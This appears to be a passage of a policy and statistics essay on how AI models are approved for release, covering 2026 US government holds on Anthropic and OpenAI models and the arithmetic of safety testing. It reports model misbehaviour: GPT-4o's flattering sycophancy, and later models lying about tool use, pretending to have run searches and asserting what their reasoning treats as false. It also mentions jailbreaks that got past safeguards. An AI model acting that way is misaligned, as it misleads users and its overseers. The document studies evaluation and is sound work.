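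Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are mandatory, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

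Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the directive (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). By then Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that detects and blocks attempts to exploit the model. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

In late June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and got the go-ahead for a broad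 launch on 8 July. It complied with the request but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government has created a licensing system anyway. It argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but together the steps let the administration set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public gets access. It adds that after the export controls hit Anthropic, a "request" to OpenAI carried an obvious threat. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

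A company with a launch date to meet may well prefer twelve days of delay to a lawsuit against a government that can pull its product from the market. The opposing argument is that a licence is a legal permission, and OpenAI could lawfully have refused to wait for one. An article in Just Security points out that the president could not create a licensing system without a statute, and predicts that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. But a court can only help a company that sues, and OpenAI agreed to the request, so there was no order for a judge to strike down.

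"Licensing" therefore fairly describes how the arrangement affected these two releases, but a normal licensing system has published criteria, a deadline and a route of appeal. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework the order called for, then declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.

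Secrecy also makes planning harder, because developers can schedule work around a known 30-day review but not around a rule they haven't seen. The action against Fable 5 came after release, so customers lost a tool they were already using, which is more disruptive than a delayed launch.

Critics also worry about what an administration might ask for in return for its approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including ones that restrict speech. Transformer suspects, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that the action against Anthropic had more to do with the administration's long feud with the company than with the model. That is possible, but two weeks later the GPT-5.6 request also held back a company with which officials had no such feud, which suggests they were at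 least partly worried about hacking. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

RANE also objects that such controls could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. The delays of 12 and 19 days were probably too short to shrink American companies' lead by much, but the damage to trust could last longer. A foreign business that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup.

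### Who should have to prove what

Two proposals associated with Anthropic would replace this arrangement with legislation, but they give the government very different powers.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace development at the frontier. Developers would have to produce much of the evidence. The government could block training it considered too risky, without waiting for harm to occur.

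The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is closer to a proof-of-harm standard. Politico published it in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

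Suppose government testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model would enable criminals to black out a city within a year. A proof-of-safety rule would block its release, because the developer could not prove the model safe. Under the leaked bill the model would be released, because the government probably could not prove that a catastrophe was imminent. "Imminent" is an especially awkward test for AI, because a model may be dangerous for months before anyone works out how to misuse it.

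What happened in June is the best argument for the court test. If the government had needed to persuade a judge, it would have had to put its evidence against Fable 5 in writing, and Anthropic could have answered it. A court also makes it harder to use safety as a pretext for punishing a company. The disadvantage is that a model can reach millions of users before a hearing, and if its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a court can't recall the copies later.

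American free-speech law suggests a compromise. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that film censors could hold back a film only briefly and had to go to court to prove their case. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way. The Center for American Progress similarly wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. It describes two bills already in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

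A short hold on release could give the government time to act while leaving it with the burden of proof. For example, the government might have 30 days to test a model and take its case to a judge, and the developer could then release the model unless the judge blocked it. The judge would still need a better standard than "imminent", or the hold would only delay the same result.

Anthropic CEO Amodei recommends a speed limit under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. They wouldn't have to prove anything, and they could release the model to customers during the wait, so the limit would slow development rather than sales. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

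Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely dangerous capabilities. On that assumption, the 14-day wait would add at most 84 days in total, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. When Amodei announced the wait, he argued that even a short delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor, and said that Anthropic might lengthen it. The value of either wait depends on how people use the time. A wait becomes an evidence requirement only if evaluators use it to test the model and can extend it when they find a problem. Otherwise, the model starts work on its successor when the wait ends, whether or not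 anyone has learned more about it.

The plan has had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The accusation has some merit, because a large developer can afford auditors and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can. But a law can exempt small developers from the most expensive duties, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold, and a limit on training the most powerful models would mainly restrict Anthropic and its largest rivals. The accusation fits the leaked bill better, because that bill would make Anthropic's models hard to block and override some of the state laws that apply to them.

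## How much evidence is enough

The strictness of a safety requirement determines how many tests are needed to show that a system meets it, regardless of who has the burden of proof. For example, showing that a chat assistant gives dangerous answers in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000 tests without a single failure. Many public safety test sets contain only a few hundred prompts.

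### The rule of three

If an assistant fails each test independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 10,000, it has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that its failure rate is lower. The chance of passing 30,000 in a row is 5%, so a team that sees no failures in 30,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

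The bound for n tests is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies follow regulatory guidance in using this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 3,000 patients had liver failure, the company can put the risk at no more than 1 in 1,000.

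A single failure greatly increases the number of tests needed. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 47,000 tests if one fails and 63,000 if two do. The pattern is similar for less strict limits. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 runs with no failures are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time. It takes 77 runs if there is one failure and 105 if there are two.

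The team has to choose its number of tests in advance. If it plans 30,000 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 47,000, it gives a bad candidate a second chance to pass. For a candidate whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit, the risk of a false release rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Some statistical bounds stay valid however often the team looks at the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses one that needs only a small multiple of the usual number of tests.

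The hypothetical self-harm requirement from the first section allowed two bad answers in 2,000 conversations. A candidate that just passes has shown a failure rate below about 1 in 320. If users have a million such conversations a week, that rate would allow about 3,100 bad answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100,000 failures for every billion queries.

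Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight public test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on a set that size 59% of the time. But if the harm occurs in 1% of answers, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. These sets can therefore rule out common harms but provide little evidence about rare ones.

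### How a strict bar holds back good candidates

A rule that allows no failures in 30,000 tests limits false releases to 5%, but it also causes many false holds. A candidate that fails once in 20,000 conversations is twice as good as required but has only a 22% chance of passing. Even a candidate ten times as good as required is held back about a quarter of the time.

The remedy is to run more tests and allow some failures. With about 194,000 tests and a limit of 12 failures, the risk of a false release stays at 5%, and the candidate twice as good as required passes 82% of the time. A zero-failure rule needs the fewest tests, but it suits only a developer whose candidates are far better than required.

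How strict the bar should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kaur derives it from how many times worse a false release is than an unnecessary delay, and from the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. If a false release is 100 times worse and the odds are even, the test has to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100 before release makes sense. Kaur calculates that favouring a halved harm rate over the original one by that factor takes 915 clean results if the original rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

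An advantage of this is that the company must state a value judgement it would otherwise make silently. But a team keen to release can choose inputs that reduce the testing required. If it declares that the odds of the model being unsafe are 1 to 10 instead of even, the required number of prompts falls from 915 to 458.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

Developers often want to know whether an update is worse than the version it replaces. This takes more data than bounding one failure rate, because chance affects both sets of results. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the standard formula for the number of cases per version:

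n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here δ is the difference the team wants to detect, σ² is the variance of a single result, and the two z values depend on the error rates. With a two-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ), the z values are 1.96 and 0.84.

Suppose the old assistant fails in 1% of conversations and the team wants to catch a rise to 1.5%. The difference is 0.005 and the variance is about 0.0123, so n is about 7,700 cases per version. If each answer takes a minute to grade, one person would need more than six weeks of full-time work to grade both sets.

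Smaller changes take many more cases to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 cases per version, and a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 163,000. Kaur found that none of the eight public test sets could reliably detect even a fall from 1% to 0.5%, which takes about 4,670 cases per version. The largest set would detect it 59% of the time.

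### When the tests are not independent

These numbers assume that each test is an independent draw from the situations the model will face. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one wording safely will probably handle the others safely. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 clean tests then count as about 8,800 independent ones, which support a claim of roughly 1 in 2,900 instead of 1 in 10,000. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation weakens the evidence from a clean record.

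Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its older model Claude 2 gave a worse answer than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. But the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were worse than the refusal. As Kaur points out, users receive answers, so the rate per answer is what matters to them, and readers can't calculate it from the published figures.

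The test inputs also have to resemble real use, because a test with no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate for kinds of input it left out.

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, and developers often test them separately on each step of a dangerous task, starting from a prepared position. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has failed all ten tests on each step of a four-step task but keeps trying. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, a developer can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support that conclusion for only 10 attempts. A developer who assumes that an agent starts over, when it actually saves its work, would therefore greatly overstate the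 evidence. Both figures also assume that the agent is no better at a step in real use than it was from the prepared position, which the tests cannot check.

### Many checks at one gate

A gate usually has more than one check. If it has twenty independent checks, and each wrongly flags a sound candidate 5% of the time, a sound candidate has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of passing them all, so the gate stops it 64% of the time. Real checks overlap, since a model that happens to score badly on one politeness test may well score badly on another, and this reduces how often the gate stops a sound candidate.

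The simplest remedy is to make each check less sensitive. If each has a false alarm rate of 0.25%, the gate as a whole stops about 5% of sound candidates. But the checks then miss more real problems unless the team collects more data. In the comparison of 1% with 1.5%, tightening the significance level from 5% to 0.25% raises the number of cases needed per version from 7,700 to about 14,700.

Alternatively, the team can rerun any failed check on new cases and hold the candidate only if it fails that check again. This also lowers the rate of false holds to about 5%, and it needs extra data only when a check fails. But if a check catches a certain fault 80% of the time, requiring it to catch the fault twice reduces the detection rate to 64%.

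The problem is worse under a proof-of-safety rule, where the candidate must show that it is safe on every check. If each check has 80% power, a sound candidate passes all twenty only about 1% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that this kind of decision rule needs a power correction. For a sound candidate to pass all twenty checks 80% of the time, each check needs about 99% power, which takes roughly two and a half times as much data as 80% power does.

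Extra checks of this kind do not increase false releases, because a candidate that is too bad on one measure must still pass the check for that measure. Schultzberg complains that companies often correct for the wrong error. Suppose an experiment has two measures that the company hopes to improve and ten that must not get worse. If the company divides its 5% significance level among all twelve, it tests each at about 0.4%, but it only needs to divide the 5% between the two it hopes to improve, which it can then test at 2.5%. The stricter level makes good changes harder to release without adding protection against bad ones.

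### The AGO study

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate that the Italian company Protom uses with its clients. The gate evaluates assistants that search a company's documents to answer questions. Clients usually have only tens to a few hundred test cases, far fewer than the formulas above require.

The gate gives each case one of four outcomes: promote (release), manual review, block or "not evaluable". A case that fails a critical check, such as one for leaks of personal data, gets "block", and a case with no results gets "not evaluable". A single blocked case blocks the whole candidate, and missing evidence can never lead to release. This is prudent, but it makes the accuracy of the critical checks very important. If they wrongly fail 1 case in 1,000, they will block 18% of sound candidates in a run of 200 cases.

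A statistical test then compares the candidate with the old version. For each category of question, it starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely. After k passes in n cases, its estimate of the pass rate becomes a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, a curve that gets narrower as cases accumulate. The program draws many plausible pass rates for both versions from these curves and calculates the regression risk:

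ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ | data)

The risk is the probability that the candidate's true pass rate, p_B, is below the old version's, p_A, by more than a tolerated margin δ, normally 3 percentage points. The gate blocks the candidate if the risk is at least 80%. By default, it sends the candidate to manual review if the risk is at least 50% but below 80%. A stricter "decision-grade" setting lowers the review threshold to 40%.

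The study tested the gate on simulated candidates whose true pass rates were 5 points below, equal to, or 5 points above the old version's. The old version passed 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the category. For comparison, a naive gate released any candidate whose observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the old version's. Each row of the table comes from 1,000 simulated comparisons and uses the stricter setting.

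| Candidate | Test cases | Naive gate releases | AGO releases | AGO sends to review | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| Worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Unchanged | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| Unchanged | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| Better | 20 | 76.7% | 71.5% | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| Better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

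At 200 cases, the AGO gate released 7.1 percentage points fewer of the worse candidates than the naive gate, but also 5.9 points fewer of the unchanged ones. Most of this protection comes from the lower review threshold. With the default threshold of 50%, the AGO gate released between 29.8% and 43.9% of worse candidates, depending on the number of cases, sometimes more than the naive gate.

The stricter gate did better on both measures with 200 cases than with 100. It released 22.2% of worse candidates, down from 29.9%, and 76.2% of unchanged ones, up from 70.0%. But 200 cases are still too few to reliably detect a drop of 5 points from this starting level, which takes about 840 cases per version according to the formula for comparing versions.

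The thresholds also explain why so many worse candidates got through. Even the stricter setting releases a candidate with a 39% chance, by the gate's estimate, of being meaningfully worse. This is much closer to requiring proof of harm to block a release than to requiring proof of safety to allow one.

The simulation cannot show what the reviewers would do. If they caught every worse candidate sent to them at 200 cases, the total released would stay at 22.2%, but if they approved half, it would be 43%, well above the naive gate's 29.3%. The simulation also assumed that every grade was correct and that a worse candidate was worse by the same amount in every category. A real update might improve most answers and ruin those about refunds. The study has no data on how candidates performed after release, so we don't know how many bad releases the gate has prevented for Protom's clients.

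### Whether AI graders can be trusted

Because people read slowly, developers often have another AI model grade the answers. Zeloni and colleagues tested how well two such graders could tell answers that the documents supported from answers that they did not, using 1,200 answers from a public collection covering 12 sets of questions. They measured the chance that a grader would score a randomly chosen supported answer above a randomly chosen unsupported one, which would be 50% with random guessing. The cheaper grader, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 60%, and GPT-4o scored 78%. GPT-4o's score ranged by subject from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on expert questions.

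The cheap grader always followed the required format and gave plausible explanations, so a team could discover that it was grading badly only by comparing its grades with existing labels. The labels in this study also came from AI models, though the people who built the collection had checked those models against human judgement.

Both graders are old, and newer ones are much better at some tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders on three benchmarks. On one with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, agreed 96% of the time. But on a benchmark of human preferences, all 21 scored between 79% and 85%. Even guesses would often match the labels by luck, and on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 85% came to only about 0.48.

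A grader can be consistent without being accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, yet its verdicts were biased by the order of the answers. Graders also disagree with each other. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a grader matched its own earlier verdict 86% of the time and another grader's 76% of the time. A team that changes graders between two versions of its assistant could easily mistake the effect of the new grader for a change in the assistant.

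The evidence on how well AI graders judge safety is mixed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. However, *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that when rating the safety of a model's reasoning, two AI graders agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (85% against 81%). The sample was only 80 examples, and the 81% agreement between people suggests that the right answer was often unclear.

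A grader's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a grader caught all 81 violations a human found in 855 cases, but it also flagged 80 harmless cases, so the measured failure rate was about twice the real one. A team that knows the grader's error rates can correct for this, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a method to do it. The correction works less well when nearly every flag is wrong. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, 30,000 tests will produce about 300 false alarms and 3 real failures.

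People can read 300 flagged answers in a day, so false alarms are manageable. Missed failures are harder to handle because nothing draws attention to them. If the grader misses 20% of failures, the team needs about 37,500 clean tests instead of 30,000. The team also has to measure how many failures the grader misses. Zeloni and colleagues require a check against at least 100 human-labelled cases, with at least 30% in the smaller class, before AI grades can block a release. If 30 of those cases are bad answers and the grader catches them all, it could still be missing almost 10% of failures, by the rule of three. The team has to repeat the check whenever it changes the grader.

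### Failures too rare to sample

No practical number of tests can provide enough evidence about the rarest and worst failures. Driverless cars are the classic example. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

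That calculation assumes the cars never kill anyone. Showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% statistical power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". They also warn that holding back a safer car would prolong the dangers of human driving. Software updates add to the problem because miles driven on an earlier version are weaker evidence about the current one.

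Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a developer could use the same fleet to show an acceptable injury rate in two months if nobody was hurt. Developers can measure a common harm in place of a rare one only if the two tend to rise and fall together. They may not, because a car that avoids minor collisions may still have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes.

The numbers for software are similar. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. For some programs, mathematical proof can replace most of the testing. If a proof covers all but a millionth of the inputs, the team only has to show that the program fails less than once in 1,000 runs on the rest, which takes about 3,000 tests. Nobody knows how to prove anything comparable about a large language model's answers.

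Statisticians have found ways to learn more from each test of a language model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers, so that they appear often enough to count, and then corrects for how much less likely the normal model is to give them. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet produced one. They then used the riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompts in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer that accepts a risk of at most 1 in a million may not accept a forecast that low if the true risk could be 1 in 100,000. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers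 did.

Another option is to replace random prompts with a test whose results are very likely to differ between safe and unsafe models. Kaur gives the example of a team of attackers who would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. The whole attack counts as one test, however many prompts the team sends, because each attempt builds on the last.

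This approach suits the dangerous capabilities in the companies' safety frameworks, where the question is whether a model can help build a weapon at all. But the 90% is an assumption until someone measures it by running the same attack on a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

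## Where evidence comes from before users are exposed

Passing thirty thousand tests provides little evidence if the inputs are nothing like what users will send. Before releasing a new model to users, a developer can gather evidence from fixed test sets, experts who try the model by hand, and people who attack it. The developer can also test the model on past conversations, or run it alongside the live service without showing users its responses.

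### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set is easy to rerun. Every version of the model answers the same questions, so if the grader also stays the same, a change in the score reflects a change in the model.

The main weakness is that people can only write tests for failures they have thought of. A test set can also be a poor guide to how often a known failure will happen. OpenAI builds one of its safety sets, Challenging Prompts, from real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of four successive OpenAI models on this set with their behaviour after release. None of the four gave an unsafe answer to the prompts about extremism, but in real use extremist answers rose from 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. On the test prompts asking for help with violent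 crime, 4.1% of GPT-5.1's answers were unsafe, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 per 100,000 to 19.7.

Hard prompts are still useful for testing how a model handles difficult requests, which developers need to know. But a release gate that uses the score as a forecast of performance after release will sometimes hold back a model that has improved and release one that has got worse. Scores also become less informative with age, particularly if developers train on similar material.

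### Expert hands-on testing

Experts who talk to a model for hours can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for. They are good at finding a change that affects most answers, such as a new tone, because a few dozen conversations are enough to reveal it. They are much worse at finding rare faults. Ten testers who each hold 50 conversations a day will hold 2,500 in a working week. If a fault appears in 1 conversation in 10,000, they have a 22% chance of seeing it at least once.

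Staff can extend this kind of testing by using the model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company gave to a limited number of its own staff. They saw failures that the pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. The pause kept the failures from reaching the public, but the staff and their systems had already been exposed.

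Hands-on testing usually produces impressions, and a release decision needs a rule for how to act on them. OpenAI had no good rule for this when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its gate

OpenAI released the update because offline evaluations and an A/B test looked good, although some expert testers were uneasy and no test tracked sycophancy.

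OpenAI's account of the training helps explain why the favourable numbers were misleading. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

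The A/B test then measured, among other things, how often users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI had already trained the model partly to win users' approval. The test was good evidence that users liked the update, but it gave little evidence about sycophancy that was independent of the training that had caused it.

OpenAI also had relevant knowledge that never entered its release review. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Its researchers were studying how models mirror users' feelings and encourage emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

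OpenAI calls the release "the wrong call", and it was. But blocking every update that makes a tester uneasy would hold back many good ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and 36 of the 90 good ones. Blocking on unease alone would then stop more than four good updates for every bad one. Using unease to trigger a targeted test would delay releases less. In this case, staff could have written a few hundred conversations in which a user states a falsehood or proposes something rash, and compared how often the old and new versions agreed. That would probably have taken days, and a few hundred cases would probably have been enough to detect a change that was obvious to the public within a weekend.

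In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to improve its other tests, including those of how well models follow its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants them to behave. Some updates would first go through an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give feedback. OpenAI would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

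OpenAI has kept several of these promises. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reported results from a sycophancy test. Emotional reliance was only a research topic at the time of the GPT-4o update, but the company now tracks it from release to release. In March 2026 it released a suite of tests for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that bad behaviour can now block a launch.

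It is harder to tell from outside whether testers' impressions now influence decisions more. The pause in internal use of the long-running model is encouraging, but it was a response to observed failures, which are easier to act on than a feeling. The promise of an alpha phase covers only "some cases", so it is almost impossible to break.

### Adversarial testing

If a red team gets a model to do something it should refuse, that one success proves the failure is possible, and the time it took is a rough measure of how hard the model is to misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) searches for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods for getting around a model's safety rules. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI could still get past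 the safeguards of every system it tested.

A few hours' work is a real obstacle to a casual user but a minor one to a determined criminal, who can also share the method once it works. So the result supports a claim about how much effort misuse takes, but not a claim that misuse is impossible. When a red team fails, the conclusion depends on how skilled the team was.

Red teams also tend to look for what malicious users might do. The GPT-4o update harmed ordinary users, whom the model flattered without being tricked into it. An expert who spends a week trying to extract weapon instructions may never notice that the model praises every business plan.

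### Replaying past conversations

A developer can take test inputs from last month's users instead of inventing them. OpenAI described its version of this method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to help word a letter to a landlord. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to the user's last message, deletes GPT-5.2's answer and has the candidate model, GPT-5.4, write a new one. Doing this for several hundred thousand conversations gives a preview of how the candidate would answer existing users.

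Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate write the next answer in surroundings as close as possible to the live service.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind, then count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
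5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is unusual because, unlike most safety test scores, a forecast of 16 bad answers per 100,000 can later turn out to be badly wrong.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the analysis. The researchers excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search, and had a GPT-5 model grade the answers.

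The simulation could be compared with the Challenging Prompts test set in 13 cases where a behaviour's real rate changed by at least 1.5 times. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%) and the test set in 7 (54%), though the sample is small. Three of the test set's six misses were on extremism, where neither model gave any unsafe answers to its prompts, so it predicted no change. Across all 27 comparable changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the test set 16 times.

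OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation can also estimate the rates themselves, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from impressively accurate to badly wrong. The rates in this table are per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
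| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best argument for the method, because the rate more than tripled and OpenAI could have known this before release. The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast.

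To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the simulated environment had been realistic, the simulated rates should have matched the real ones. For the worst forecasts they did not, so most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live service. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed the difference it suspects was mainly responsible, but measuring how much that helps will require forecasts for another release.

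The forecast for emotional reliance matters more for catching another problem like GPT-4o's. It predicted a slight fall, but the actual rate was about two and a half times the old one. Anyone using this forecast to decide whether to release the model would have been falsely reassured. The forecast may have missed the increase because reliance builds up over a long exchange, while the simulation replaces only one answer. But in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

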